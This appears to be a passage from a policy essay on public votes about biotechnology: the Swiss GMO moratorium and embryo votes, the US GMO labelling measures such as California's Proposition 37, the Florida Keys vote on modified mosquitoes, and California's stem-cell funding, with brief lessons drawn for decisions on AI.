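NRP 59 published its conclusions in August 2012. The researchers found that genetic engineering itself caused no environmental harm, such as damage to soil or useful insects. They thought modified and unmodified crops could grow in the same country if farmers kept them apart. But the modified crops then available would have brought Swiss farmers little profit.

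By then parliament had already extended the moratorium once, to November 2013, partly to wait for these results. After the results proved reassuring, parliament extended it again, to the end of 2017, and has since extended it to the end of 2021, 2025 and now 2030. For the latest extension, a parliamentary committee first proposed two years because the government was late with new rules, but parliament settled on five. The moratorium that voters approved for five years will therefore have lasted 25. No extension has gone to a public vote, although opponents could have forced one with 50,000 signatures.

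The new evidence on risk therefore did not change the decision, though this does not mean parliament ignored the science. NRP 59 had answered the question of environmental harm fairly well, and its finding on profits gave farmers no reason to want the crops. But politicians could not learn from it whether consumers wanted a GMO-free countryside. The 2005 text also did not state which findings would end the moratorium. Drafters of an AI moratorium meant to allow time for research could avoid this problem by specifying in advance which findings would end it.

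Before the vote, the EKAH (2005), the federal ethics commission on biotechnology, considered whether a moratorium would give people time to get used to the technology and judge it properly. Only a minority of its members found this a convincing reason for one. People do not necessarily learn much about a product they never see, and Swiss shoppers have had little chance to see genetically modified food. When Philipp Aerni and colleagues sold clearly labelled bread made with organic, conventional and modified maize at market stalls, a fair number of customers bought the modified kind.

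### Do voters accept medicine and reject farming?

A common explanation of the Swiss results is that voters accept genetic engineering in medicine but reject it in agriculture. Three later votes on embryos allow a rough test of this explanation.

In 2004 opponents forced a vote on a law allowing researchers to take stem cells from embryos left over from fertility treatment. The embryos could be no more than seven days old, the couple had to consent, and creating embryos for research stayed illegal. In 2015 voters changed the constitution to let doctors create as many embryos as a treatment required, which made it practical to test them before choosing one. In 2016 voters approved the law that allowed such tests for serious hereditary diseases and chromosomal abnormalities. Disability organisations had warned that couples would come under pressure to reject embryos with Down's syndrome.

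| Vote | Proposal | Type of vote | Yes | Government's side won? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | Ban modified animals, releases of GMOs and related patents | Popular initiative | 33.3% | Yes |
| November 2004 | Allow research on stem cells from surplus embryos | Referendum on a law | 66.4% | Yes |
| November 2005 | Keep GMOs out of farming for five years | Popular initiative | 55.7% | No |
| June 2015 | Change the constitution to make embryo testing practical | Referendum on an amendment | 61.9% | Yes |
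| June 2016 | Allow embryo testing | Referendum on a law | 62.4% | Yes |

The explanation fits all five results, unlike the theories that voters simply follow the government or simply prefer the status quo. Voters approved the 2005 moratorium, which the government opposed, and embryo testing, which had been illegal. Still, five votes are few, and the 1998 initiative covered animals, crops and patents together. It counts as a medical vote mainly because its opponents succeeded in making it about medicine.

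Support also varied widely within each field, depending on the purpose. Braun reports surveys from 1998 in which 66% supported modifying animals to advance medical knowledge, but only 11% supported it to make farm animals more productive. Purpose mattered less for plants, though it still made a difference. Modified crops were acceptable to 64% if they reduced world hunger and 61% if they needed less fertiliser, but to only 39% if they lowered prices and 25% if they increased the variety of food. Years later, a majority voted to keep modified crops off Swiss farms.

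Approval for medicine is also limited. In *Experts' perspectives on human gene editing in Switzerland*, specialists described the public as cautious and reluctant to interfere with nature, even for medical purposes. *Challenges for the legislation enabling egg donation in Switzerland* explains that a 1998 Swiss law banned egg donation, which medical guidelines had previously allowed.

A better explanation is probably that voters consider what a technology is for and who gains from it. Curing a disease is an obvious benefit to almost everyone. The modified crops on the market in 2005 mostly resisted insects or weedkillers, which helped seed companies and some foreign growers, and the Swiss Farmers' Union did not want them. If this explanation is right, a modified plant with a benefit that people care about could win a vote, and the next initiative may test that.

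### The Food Protection Initiative

New techniques have made the definition of a GMO much more contentious since 2005. Older genetic engineering usually inserted a gene from another species. With genome editing tools such as CRISPR/Cas9, breeders can change a plant's own genes at a chosen point, sometimes in a way that could also have occurred naturally. Swiss law still treats the edited plants as GMOs, so the moratorium covers them.

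In 2022 parliament told the government to draft separate rules for these plants. The draft, which the government put out for comment in April 2025, would make approval easier if the authorities had already found the environmental risks of comparable plants acceptable. The Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei objected in *Neues Gentechnik-Spezialgesetz hebelt Vorsorgeprinzip aus und führt Konsument:innen in die Irre* (2025) that this would open loopholes in the risk checks and restrict consumers' choice. The alliance, which led the 1998 campaign under an earlier name, wants the Gene Technology Act to keep covering the new techniques.

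The farmers' union that helped win the 2005 vote has moved closer to the other side. In its response to the draft, the Schweizer Bauernverband (2025) wrote that the new techniques could help a great deal against pests and disease. The union also wants faster breeding, since conventional methods take 10 to 15 years for annual crops and up to 25 for perennials such as fruit trees. NRP 59's reassuring findings about risk had not ended the moratorium, but the prospect of useful plants seems to have changed the mind of the union, which had been the moratorium's most important supporter.

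The opponents handed in the Food Protection Initiative in Bern on 27 February 2026. According to Marjanović (2026), in *New initiative wants to ban genetically modified meat*, it has four main demands:

- The authorities must assess the risks of a GMO and approve it before anyone grows or sells it.
- Sellers must label GMOs.
- The federal government must protect GMO-free farming.
- Nobody may hold patents on GMO-free seed.

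The Lebensmittelschutz-Initiative (2025) would not ban modified meat, which would need approval like any other GMO. Its text also classifies organisms made with new genomic techniques as GMOs, so an ordinary law could not exempt them.

The sponsors seem to have learned from the 1998 vote, as they propose a permanent system of approval instead of a total ban. The Social Democratic politician Ueli Schmezer, a supporter, said "We are not fundamentally against genetic engineering." Watson's *133'000 Unterschriften für Lebensmittelschutz-Initiative gesammelt* reports that over 50 organisations support the initiative, including Bio Suisse, which represents organic farmers. If the farmers' union opposes it, the yes side will lack the ally that was decisive in 2005.

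On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved easier rules for plants made with new breeding techniques. The same day, in a statement titled *Neue Züchtungsverfahren* (2026), scienceindustries, the association of Swiss chemical and pharmaceutical companies, called on Switzerland to loosen its own rules.

The sponsors say they collected more than 133,000 signatures, a third more than they needed, so the initiative has almost certainly qualified. The government has a year from the submission of the signatures to give parliament its opinion, or 18 months if it drafts a counter-proposal. Parliament then has until August 2028 to make its recommendation, and the vote must follow within ten months. Unless parliament takes an extra year, the Swiss will vote by the middle of 2029, about 18 months before the moratorium runs out.

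## American votes on labelling modified food

By 2012, about 90% of the maize, soybeans and sugar beet grown in the United States came from genetically engineered seed, but American shoppers, unlike Swiss ones, could not avoid modified food by reading the label. Between 2012 and 2014, voters in four states rejected measures to make labels compulsory, in three cases by narrow margins. Unlike Maui's moratorium, none of these measures would have stopped anyone from growing or eating modified crops.

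| Vote | Question | Raised in favour | Raised against | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Proposition 37, November 2012 | Label modified food and stop companies from calling it "natural"? | $10.6 million | $44.4 million | 48.6% |
| Washington Initiative 522, November 2013 | Label modified food and seeds? | About $8 million | About $22 million | 48.9% |
| Oregon Measure 92, November 2014 | Label modified food? | About $8 million | About $21 million | 49.97% |
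| Colorado Proposition 105, November 2014 | Label modified food? | About $1 million | About $17 million | 34.5% |

The opponents, mostly seed and food companies, raised more than $100 million in total. Their fundraising advantage was greatest in Colorado, where the measure did worst. But Colorado was also the least Democratic of the four states, and donors may have avoided a yes campaign that looked likely to lose. In Oregon the no side won by only 837 votes out of 1.5 million, though it raised about $28 for every vote it received, compared with about $7 in California.

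### What Proposition 37 would have required

Supporters handed in about 970,000 signatures, nearly twice the 504,760 they needed, and paid about $1.5 million to collect them, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 37, Mandatory Labeling of Genetically Engineered Food Initiative (2012)*. From July 2014, the measure would have required the words "Genetically Engineered" on modified fruit and vegetables. Processed food would have carried "Partially Produced with Genetic Engineering", which makers could choose to begin with "May be". The label would not have had to say which ingredient was modified.

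Proposition 37 exempted alcohol, restaurant meals, certified organic food, and meat, milk and eggs from animals that had eaten modified feed. Soya milk could therefore need a label when cow's milk did not. In the Los Angeles Times' *Support for Proposition 37 is slipping, poll finds*, the campaign for the measure explained that feed is hard to trace and that European laws exempt it too. It added that restaurants don't have to list ingredients, and that including alcohol might have broken California's rule that an initiative must stick to one subject. These reasons are sensible, but they take much longer to explain than the difference in how the two milks were treated.

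Other clauses were harder to defend. Anyone could have sued over a missing label without proving harm, and the law would have set the damage at no less than the full price of every mislabelled package. Shops would have carried most of the burden, because they would have had to document why each unlabelled product was exempt (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2012). The ban on the word "natural" applied to any food that met the measure's definition of either "genetically engineered" or "processed". The second definition included pressing and milling, so the ban, read literally, covered ordinary olive oil. The state's official analysis warned that courts might apply the ban to "all" processed foods, modified or not. After supporters sued, a judge changed "all" to "some" in the analysis.

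### How support fell

In mid-September 2012, a poll for the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times found 61% in favour of the measure and 25% against. A month later the figures were 44% and 42%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 37 is in dead heat amid ad blitz*. Support fell even faster in a separate series of online polls from Pepperdine University and a business group. Truthout's *Support for California GMO Labeling Proposal Drops Following Industry-Funded Ad Blitz* (2012) reported 67% support in mid-September, 48% in early October and 39% at the end of the month. The measure lost with 48.6% of the vote, a much narrower defeat than the last of these polls suggested.

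The no campaign's television advertising started in early October, which fits the timing of the drop in support. Pepperdine's pollster called the result "a great example of the power of advertising". But KVPR's *New Poll Shows GMO Labeling Prop Losing Support* (2012) reports that only 43% of the voters in that poll said they had seen any advertising about the measure. To cause a 19-point drop on its own, advertising would have had to change the minds of more than four in ten of the voters who saw it within about two weeks. News stories and newspaper editorials probably contributed too.

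McFadden and Lusk (2013), in *Effects of Cost and Campaign Advertising on Support for California’s Proposition 37*, tested two real campaign ads on 1,003 Californians from an online panel in late September. They asked people how they would vote, asked supporters whether a rise in food prices would change their minds, showed each person one of the ads at random, and then asked about the vote again. Support fell from about 75% to 59% among people who saw the ad against the proposition, but stayed at 76% among those who saw the ad for it, which compared biotechnology companies to the tobacco industry.

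The experiment can't show how well the yes ad would have worked by itself, because every respondent saw an ad and supporters had just been thinking about food prices. The 17-point difference between the two groups is more reliable, and it is large for a single viewing. But the economists measured it minutes after the viewing, while Californians voted weeks after the first ads.

#### Prices and exemptions

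The No on 37 campaign's flyer, *Information About Proposition 37*, called the measure a "hidden food tax" that would cost an average family hundreds of dollars a year. The campaign's highest estimate, about $400, came from a consultancy it had hired. The average American household spent roughly $3,900 on groceries in 2012, so $400 would have been a rise of about 10%. The Regulatory Review's *Proposition 37* gives estimates from 0.17% to 10%.

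Most of this gap comes from different predictions of what companies would do. Printing a few extra words costs very little, but replacing modified ingredients with conventional or organic ones is expensive. UC Davis School of Law's *California’s Proposition 37* suggested that companies might reformulate their products, based on how they had reacted to similar laws.

Food prices mattered to voters. In McFadden and Lusk's survey, nearly half of the supporters changed their vote when asked to assume a price rise, which averaged 15%. The economists estimated that the average Californian would accept a rise of 13.8%, or perhaps only 6.9%, because people tend to overstate what they would pay. By the lower estimate, a typical voter who believed the $400 claim would have voted no. Costs to the state mattered less. A majority still supported the measure in September after hearing about these costs,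 according to East County Magazine's *Poll Finds Ballot Measure to Require Labeling of Genetically Modified Foods* (2012).

Direct experimental evidence supports the exemptions as an explanation, because the "no" ad that McFadden and Lusk tested was about exemptions, not prices. The exemptions also helped turn newspapers against the measure. Ballotpedia lists 17 editorials against it and four in favour. Several of the opposing papers, including the Contra Costa Times, supported labelling in principle but objected to the drafting or the lawsuits. The advertising was largely about prices and exemptions, so the three are not really competing explanations.

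#### Unsure voters and party loyalty

Many voters never had a firm opinion. In early October, Pepperdine found 48% in favour and 11.5% undecided, while SurveyUSA found 39% in favour and 31% undecided. Undecided voters seem to have leaned towards no. If everyone who had decided by the Los Angeles Times' October poll voted as they said they would, the remaining 14% must have voted no by about two to one. This can explain the narrow defeat, but not the fall in support from 61% to 44%, because the share of undecided voters was the same in both polls.

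Party loyalty explains a good deal about who voted yes. *GM Labeling Regulation by Plebiscite* (Bovay and Alston, 2016) compared results across California's precincts and found that support for Democrats was the main predictor of support for Proposition 37. According to their *Correction* (2017), a precinct that gave Barack Obama 10 points more of the two-party vote gave the measure about 5 points more, other things being equal. Precinct results can mislead about individuals, but McFadden and Lusk also found that liberals were more likely to support the measure. Party loyalty does not explain why support fell, since the number of Democrats in California hardly changed in six weeks.

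In Food Safety News' *Lies, Dirty Tricks and $45 Million Kill GMO Labeling in California*, a supporter of labelling complained that opponents of California's measure had advertised in mailers designed to look as if they came from the Democratic Party, which had endorsed the measure.

### The votes in Washington, Oregon and Colorado

Support fell in much the same way in Washington a year later. The Elway Poll found 66% in favour of Initiative 522 in September 2013 and 46% in October. Opposition was especially strong in farming areas. In Chelan County, known for its apples, 67% voted no, according to the returns in the Washington Secretary of State's *Initiative to the Legislature 522 Concerns labeling of genetically-engineered foods* (2013).

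Food companies had faced angry customers after paying for the campaign in California. In Washington the Grocery Manufacturers Association, their trade body, collected money from them and gave about $11 million to the campaign against labelling under its own name. The state's attorney general sued, and the association disclosed the companies' names before the election. In 2022 Washington's Supreme Court upheld an $18 million penalty against it for hiding the donors.

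Oregon's Measure 92, which a citizens' panel had reviewed for voters, came closest to passing. Colorado's measure lost by almost two to one. The Democratic Party in Boulder County, home to the liberal university town of Boulder, did not endorse it. The Genetic Literacy Project's *No Love in Boulder for Colorado’s GMO Labeling Proposition* (2014) suggested that local scientists might have influenced the party. The writer had spoken to a dozen of them, and none supported the measure or worried about the safety of modified food. The suggestion is only a guess, because the sample is small and the site is sympathetic to biotechnology.

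Bovay and Alston used the California results to estimate that Proposition 37 would have won a majority in 2012 only in Hawaii, Rhode Island and Vermont. The defeats in Washington, Oregon and Colorado fit that estimate, although the economists published it after those votes.

### Disputed expert claims in California

In the official voter guide, the no campaign based much of its case on scientific authority. Some of its claims were accurate, but several gave voters a wrong impression of what the experts had said.

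#### The Food and Drug Administration

The guide told voters that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says such a labelling policy would "be inherently misleading". A mailer repeated the phrase beside the agency's logo and applied it to "a labeling policy like Prop 37". An FDA spokeswoman told KPBS that the agency had made no such statement about Proposition 37 (*Supporters Of GMO Labeling Call ‘No On 37’ Campaign Mailers ‘Criminal’*). The No on 37 campaign replied that the words came from a 2009 report to the World Health Organization and the United Nations.

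Haro von Mogel (2012) published the original passage in *The FDA, The FBI, and Prop 37*, which says compulsory labels "would likely be inherently misleading" because they suggest that modified food is different or less safe. The government had criticised this kind of label, but the campaign dropped "likely" from the quotation, and the logo made it look as if the agency had taken sides in a state election. The campaign defended the quotation and does not seem to have corrected it.

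The yes campaign then accused its opponents of inventing the quotation and complained to the Justice Department. Four days before the election, it announced that the FBI had opened an investigation. The US attorney replied that there was no investigation and that his office had only passed the complaint to the FDA. According to Haro von Mogel, who writes for a blog that supports biotechnology, the campaign removed almost all its references to an investigation but did not apologise.

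#### The nutritionists and the man from Stanford

The guide also listed the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics among the bodies that had found modified food safe. The Academy objected that this came from an expired 2006 position and that it had no position on labelling, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Prop 37 voter guide has confused voters and misrepresented our position* (2012). The Academy noticed the listing only in October, after the guide had come out.

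In a television ad, the no campaign presented Henry Miller as a doctor from "Stanford University", standing on what looked like its campus. Miller, who had founded the FDA's biotechnology office, worked for the Hoover Institution, a conservative think tank based at Stanford. The university, which takes no position on ballot measures, objected. The campaign changed the caption and the background, but two later mailers repeated the error, according to *University objects to ‘No on 37’ ad, mailers implying Stanford endorsement* (Phillips, 2012).

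#### Doctors and scientific academies

The American Medical Association did say in June 2012 that there was "no scientific justification for special labeling" of these foods. The no campaign left out the rest of the sentence, which limited the claim to modified foods "as a class". The same policy asked for mandatory safety assessments before such foods went on sale, which American law did not require. The yes campaign pointed this out in a fact sheet, which Food Poisoning Bulletin carried in *Yes on Prop 37 Addresses Myths and Facts*.

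Both sides quoted the World Health Organization selectively. It had said that the modified foods then on the international market were unlikely to be a health risk, which helped the no side. In *FBI investigating No on 37 campaign*, the campaign group GMWatch emphasised that the organization had also said nobody could make general statements about the safety of all modified food.

The same page quotes a spokeswoman for the National Academy of Sciences as saying the Academy had not evaluated whether modified food was safe to eat. But an Academy committee had published a report on the subject in 2004, which found no documented harm to people's health and recommended assessing new foods individually. The voter guide's claim that the Academy had "concluded that biotech foods are safe" was a simplification, but the spokeswoman's reported statement was also misleading.

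### The Séralini study

On 19 September 2012, seven weeks before the vote in California, the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues published a study of 200 rats in the journal *Food and Chemical Toxicology*. For two years they had given some rats a modified maize that tolerates the weedkiller Roundup, others Roundup in their water, and others both. They reported more tumours and earlier deaths in these rats than in rats that had neither. Reporters who wanted to see the paper before publication had to promise not to show it to other scientists, so the first stories appeared without independent criticism.

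The study had ten rats of each sex in each group, while the usual guideline for cancer studies is at least 50. The breed also develops many tumours in old age whatever it eats. Two of the ten females in the control group died early, compared with seven of ten in the worst-affected group that ate the maize. If the maize had no effect, a single comparison would still show a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. The study had nine treated groups of each sex, so it is not surprising that one of them differed this much from the controls.

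The study still became part of the debate over Proposition 37. The Idyllwild Town Crier, a local paper, wrote that the study had shown "some connection to tumor development". According to another news story, reprinted in GMWatch's *GM food safety debated in California*, scientists had quickly dismissed it. European regulators rejected its conclusions the same autumn.

The journal retracted the paper in November 2013, a year after the vote. The journal's editor found no fraud but called the results inconclusive. Séralini's supporters suspected industry pressure, partly because the journal had recently taken on a former Monsanto scientist as an editor, and another journal republished the paper in 2014. In a later EU-funded study, scientists fed maize of the same type to larger groups of rats for up to two years and found no harm. That evidence came too late for the 2012 vote, but Séralini's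 paper doesn't appear to have helped the yes side much, since support fell sharply in the weeks after it came out.

### Safety and the right to know

Most major scientific bodies agreed by 2012 that the modified foods on sale were as safe as other food, and the National Academies confirmed this in a large review in 2016. This removes one reason for a label, but not the one supporters put first in the voter guide, a right to know what is in one's food. Shoppers may object to patents on seeds, or want to avoid crops sprayed with weedkiller, without believing the food will make them ill. The Regulatory Review compares such labels with kosher and vegetarian labels, which also serve people's preferences.

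Opponents could answer that kosher labels are voluntary. Anyone who wanted to avoid modified food could already buy organic products, so it was unclear why everyone else should pay for compulsory labels. Carter, Gruère and colleagues (2012), in *California's Proposition 37*, predicted that shoppers would have less choice and imprecise information, such as "May be Partially Produced with Genetic Engineering".

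Experts cannot decide for voters whether the information is worth its cost. Patrice Sutton, a public health researcher who considered the science uncertain, called labelling "a value-laden decision" in UCSF's *Genetically Modified Food Labeling Through the Lens of Public Health* (2012), and it remains one even if the science is settled.

Some scientific organisations went beyond the question of safety and opposed labels. Scientific American's *Prop 37 Loses, Scientists Cheer* lists the American Association for the Advancement of Science among them. The association's board had warned in October 2012 that compulsory labels would mislead and falsely alarm consumers. This was a prediction about how shoppers would react, on which geneticists have no special expertise, and it could soon be tested in Vermont.

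### Vermont and the federal law

Vermont's politicians considered a labelling law for modified food in 2012 but feared that companies would sue, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *A Fight Over Food Labels in California* (2012). In 1996, a federal court had stopped the state from requiring labels on milk from hormone-treated cows. The legislature still passed a labelling law for modified food in 2014, without a public vote. The Grocery Manufacturers Association sued, but a judge refused to suspend the law, and labels became compulsory on 1 July 2016.

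Campbell, General Mills and several other large companies chose to label their products nationwide instead of printing separate packages for Vermont, a state of about 625,000 people. Some companies stopped selling certain products there. But the big brands mostly added words to their packages and kept their recipes, which counts against the assumption behind the $400 claim in California.

Four weeks later, on 29 July, Obama signed a federal law that barred states from requiring their own labels and ordered the Department of Agriculture to write a national standard. The food industry had fought state labels for years, but it supported the law because one national rule was easier to comply with than several state ones.

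The national standard became compulsory in 2022 and is weaker than Vermont's. Supporters of Proposition 37 had asked for plain words on the package, but the national standard uses the less familiar word "bioengineered" and originally let companies put the information behind a QR code. The department also left out highly refined ingredients, such as sugar and oil, if tests could not detect modified genetic material in them. The Ninth Circuit ruled in October 2025 that this exclusion was based on a legal error.

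### What the labels did to attitudes

Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared surveys of about 7,900 people, conducted in Vermont and the rest of the country between 2014 and 2017. They reported in 2018 that opposition to modified food fell by 19% in Vermont after labelling began, relative to the rest of the country. This may be because people feel more in control when they can see what they are buying. The finding is the opposite of what the scientific organisations had predicted, but it comes from one small state where labels were compulsory for only a few weeks, and labelled products also reached shops elsewhere.

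Using sales data, Aaron Adalja and colleagues found in 2023 that Vermont's compulsory labels had no clear effect on demand for the labelled products. Shoppers who wanted to avoid modified food could already look for voluntary "non-GMO" labels. People bought more "non-GMO" products in states where legislation or a ballot measure had drawn attention to the issue, so the political debate seems to have changed shopping habits more than the compulsory labels did.

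## Votes on releasing modified mosquitoes and funding stem-cell research

The labelling measures and the Swiss initiatives covered whole classes of products. In November 2016, officials in the Florida Keys, a chain of islands with about 75,000 residents, asked voters whether the British company Oxitec should test one particular modified mosquito there. Of all these precedents, this vote comes closest to one on releasing a single AI model. California voted in 2004 and 2020 on whether to fund stem-cell research, and voters had to weigh benefits that might take decades to arrive.

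### How Oxitec's mosquito works

The mosquito *Aedes aegypti* spreads dengue, Zika and yellow fever. It breeds in flowerpots, gutters and other small containers around houses, where inspectors miss much of it. Existing mosquito control in the Florida Keys was at best 50% effective, according to the FDA's *Environmental Assessment for Investigational Use of Aedes aegypti OX513A* (2016). Doctors there diagnosed 88 cases of locally caught dengue in 2009 and 2010.

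Oxitec's strain, OX513A, carries an added gene for a protein that, in large amounts, stops cells from making the other proteins they need. The antibiotic tetracycline blocks this effect, so larvae reared with it survive. The company releases the adult males, which do not bite. Their offspring with wild females inherit the gene but develop without the antibiotic, and more than 95% die before adulthood. A second added gene makes the larvae fluoresce red, which lets researchers identify them in samples.

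The method needs huge numbers of insects. *Suppression of a Field Population of Aedes aegypti in Brazil* estimated that, in a trial lasting over a year in Juazeiro, Brazil, about 32 released males had the same mating success as one wild male. The wild population still fell by 95% according to adult traps and 81% according to egg traps, compared with a neighbouring area. For the Florida trial, Oxitec planned to release three million males in Key Haven, a small community near Key West.

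### What the regulators found

On 5 August 2016 the FDA, which treated the mosquito as an animal drug, concluded that the trial would not significantly affect the environment. Its *Finding of No Significant Impact* (2016) allowed for sorting errors of up to 0.2%, or as many as 6,000 biting females among three million insects. But those females would live only two or three days, and the dengue virus needs 10 to 14 days inside a mosquito before a bite can pass it on.

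The FDA assessed each risk by combining the chance of exposure with the chance that exposure would cause harm. It expressed these chances in words such as "highly unlikely" and "extremely low", relying on professional judgement and a good deal of data from Oxitec. It rated every risk "negligible". Friends of the Earth's *Feds approval of GE mosquito release doesnt account for risk* set out environmental groups' demand for a fuller study.

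The FDA was confident largely because the trial was reversible. Once releases stopped, the modified insects would die out and the wild population would recover. Durland Fish, a professor of microbial diseases at Yale, objected to the same feature, because the district would have to keep buying mosquitoes to keep the wild population down. "This is expensive. And you can't stop doing it," he said in KFF Health News' *Genetically Engineered Mosquitoes Split A Straw-Poll Vote In The Florida Keys* (2016).

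Fish also warned that another disease-carrying mosquito, *Aedes albopictus*, might move in. In Panama, Oxitec's males had cut the target population by 82% without an increase in *Aedes albopictus*. This is reassuring about a short trial, but because the result covers only 84 days, it is weak evidence about permanent use.

### The two ballot questions

Oxitec liked Key Haven because water surrounds most of it and it had room for a release area, a comparison area and a buffer between them. WGCU's *GMO Mosquito Vote Moved to November Ballot* (2016) reported that some residents were angry that nobody had consulted them. The five elected commissioners of the Florida Keys Mosquito Control District then agreed to an advisory vote in Key Haven alone. Most of the commissioners said they would abide by the result, according to Fox News' *GMO mosquito plan headed for residents vote in Florida Keys*.

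Two commissioners, Phil Goodman and Tom McDonald, feared having to hold a vote on every new method of mosquito control. The board decided 3–2 to keep the residents' vote, but moved it from August to November (Konk Life's *Florida Keys delays residents’ vote on GMO mosquitoes*). By election day, there was also a ballot question for voters in Monroe County, which includes the Keys.

Voters in Key Haven were asked whether they favoured "an effectiveness trial in Key Haven using genetically modified mosquitoes", and the county's question replaced "Key Haven" with "Monroe County, Florida". Both questions added that the purpose was to suppress an invasive mosquito that carries disease. Mentioning this hoped-for benefit but not the possible harms probably helped the yes side a little.

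Opponents said they did not want to be guinea pigs and wanted long-term research. Some of what people had heard was false, including early reports that blamed modified mosquitoes for birth defects during Brazil's Zika outbreak. *Awareness and Support of Release of Genetically Modified “Sterile” Mosquitoes* (Ernst, Haenchen and colleagues, 2015) found that only half of Key West residents knew of the proposal early on, and that half of those supported it.

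Key Haven rejected the trial by 419 votes to 224, or 65%, while the county approved it by 23,218 to 16,912, or 58% (Roen, in *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test*). Goodman, who chaired the board, thought Key Haven's voters had received bad information about safety. That may be true of some of them, but they were also the only voters who knew the insects were planned for release in their own neighborhood, and the Keys had had no locally transmitted cases of Zika.

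When the commissioners promised to follow the voters, only Key Haven was going to vote. The promise became ambiguous once Key Haven voted no and the county voted yes. On 19 November the board voted 3–2 to hold the trial somewhere else in the Keys. KUNC's *Florida Keys Approves Trial Of Genetically Modified Mosquitoes To Fight Zika* reports that commissioners ruled out Key Haven because its voters had said no. In effect, the board took the county's yes as permission to look for another site.

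### The later releases

Oxitec never released OX513A in Florida. It switched to a new strain, OX5034, whose added gene kills only females, so males survive and can pass it on for a few generations. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took over from the FDA and approved the new trial in May 2020.

The 2016 vote was about a different modified mosquito, and some residents asked for a new vote. The board refused, according to *750 Million Genetically Engineered Mosquitoes Approved for Release in Florida Keys*, a Frank Report blog post that relies heavily on the opponents' case. The board approved the trial in August 2020.

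Over seven months in 2021, Oxitec released nearly 5 million modified male mosquitoes on Cudjoe, Ramrod and Vaca Keys. In a webinar held before it had published the data, the company reported that every female that inherited the gene died before adulthood, and that the gene disappeared from the wild population after a few generations. But the trial was not designed to measure a fall in mosquito numbers or any effect on health, as Wilcox noted in *First US Field Test of GM Mosquitoes Begins in Florida*.

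The releases ended in November 2023 after three seasons. *Florida Keys Mosquito Control District-Oxitec Mosquito Project Reaches Successful Conclusion* (2023), a press statement by the two partners, claimed that the males "can reduce the local abundance" of the species. No peer-reviewed results from Florida seem to have followed.

The published evidence for OX5034 comes from Brazil. In *New self-sexing Aedes aegypti strain eliminates barriers*, researchers collected eggs from treated areas and hatched 12,902 larvae that carried the gene. None of the 4,193 that reached adulthood was female. This is strong evidence that the gene works as intended, but nobody has shown that it prevents dengue in Florida. *The Mosquito Man Was Right* (Adalja, 2026) reports that three Florida counties declared emergencies over locally caught dengue in September 2026.

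Another company, MosquitoMate, infects male mosquitoes with *Wolbachia*, a common insect bacterium, so that their matings produce no living offspring. *Driving towards ecotechnologies* calls the two companies' males functionally equivalent but describes very different public reactions to them, possibly because an infection seems more natural than an edited genome. Google, which has also worked with *Wolbachia*, has asked the EPA for permission to release 32 million mosquitoes in Florida over two years (George, 2026, *Google wants to release 32 million invasive mosquitoes in Florida. Here's why*).

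### Who counted as the affected public

Political theorists call the question of who should be in the electorate the "boundary problem." Frederick Whelan pointed out in 1983 that a vote cannot settle it, because somebody would first have to choose who could take part in that vote.

In the Keys, the result depended on whether votes were counted in Key Haven or across the county. Only 643 people voted in Key Haven, compared with 40,130 on the county question. Even if all 643 had voted no on the county question, about 57% of the county's voters would still have voted yes. If the neighbourhood had the final say, a few hundred people could keep the trial out of a site Oxitec considered almost perfect.

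Key Haven's residents had the stronger claim to a say based on exposure, since the mosquitoes would have flown around their homes and travel only a few hundred yards in their lives. The rest of the county also had a claim, because it had suffered from dengue, paid for mosquito control, and stood to benefit if the method worked. Further away, Miami-Dade County, with 2.7 million people, was considering the same mosquitoes. A petition against the trial had more than 168,000 signatures, over twice the population of the Keys, so most signers must have lived elsewhere.

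*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* suggests that the whole process could count as a model of fair democratic decision-making, because Key Haven did not have to accept a risk it had refused and Oxitec could go where opposition was weaker. It also reports that critics objected that the company and environmental groups had influenced voters and officials so heavily that the results might not reflect what people wanted.

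The board's compromise was reasonable, but nobody had asked voters outside Key Haven whether they would accept the trial in their own neighbourhood. Key Haven was the planned site in 2016, so people on Cudjoe Key could vote yes without expecting any modified mosquitoes at home. Goodman said that only two precincts in the county had voted no, which is some evidence that other places would have agreed to host the trial. The board could have asked every precinct whether it would host the trial, and then chosen among those that said yes.

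Moving a release to a place where the voters are willing works if what is released stays there, but an AI model on the internet reaches every neighbourhood at once.

### Proposition 71

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, and researchers hope to use them to replace cells that disease or injury has destroyed. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research to cell lines that already existed. Robert Klein, a California property developer whose son had diabetes, led a campaign for the state to fund the research instead.

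In November 2004, 59% of Californian voters approved Proposition 71, which authorised $3 billion in bonds for stem-cell research. The state would repay the bonds with about another $3 billion in interest. The proposition also created a grant-making agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), and added a right to conduct such research to the state constitution. Swiss voters also approved stem-cell research that November.

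Nobel laureates including Paul Berg of Stanford supported the campaign. The actor Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's disease, appeared in its advertisements, as did Christopher Reeve, who had been paralysed in a riding accident and died about three weeks before the vote. Supporters said the research could lead to treatments for conditions including cancer, diabetes, Alzheimer's disease and spinal injuries. Opponents objected to the destruction of embryos, the cost, weak public oversight and the medical risks to women who would provide eggs.

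The campaign also commissioned an economic study from Laurence Baker of Stanford and the consultant Bruce Deal. By their estimate, the research would pay for itself by bringing the state $6.4 billion to $12.6 billion in revenue and health-cost savings over about 30 years, including at least $537 million in royalties.

Lawsuits held up the bonds until 2007. In 2012 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, praised CIRM's scientific programme but criticised its board. Many board members came from universities that received CIRM grants, and the committee recommended a majority of independent members. CIRM had paid for the review, which makes the criticism more credible. In response, the agency had the university members abstain from votes on grants but kept the board's basic structure.

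The San Francisco Chronicle investigated the results in 2018 and found that CIRM's funding had not yet led to any federally approved therapy, and that the state had received one royalty payment, of $190,000. Regulators approved two cancer drugs that drew partly on CIRM-funded research soon afterwards, but both are pills rather than stem-cell therapies.

The most impressive result was a treatment for babies born with almost no immune system. Doctors took a child's own blood-forming stem cells, added a working copy of the faulty gene and returned them. In 2021 Donald Kohn of UCLA and colleagues reported that the treatment, which CIRM had helped to fund, had worked in 48 of 50 children in the United States and Britain. The disease is extremely rare, however, and the treatment did not use embryonic stem cells, which were the reason state funding had seemed necessary in 2004.

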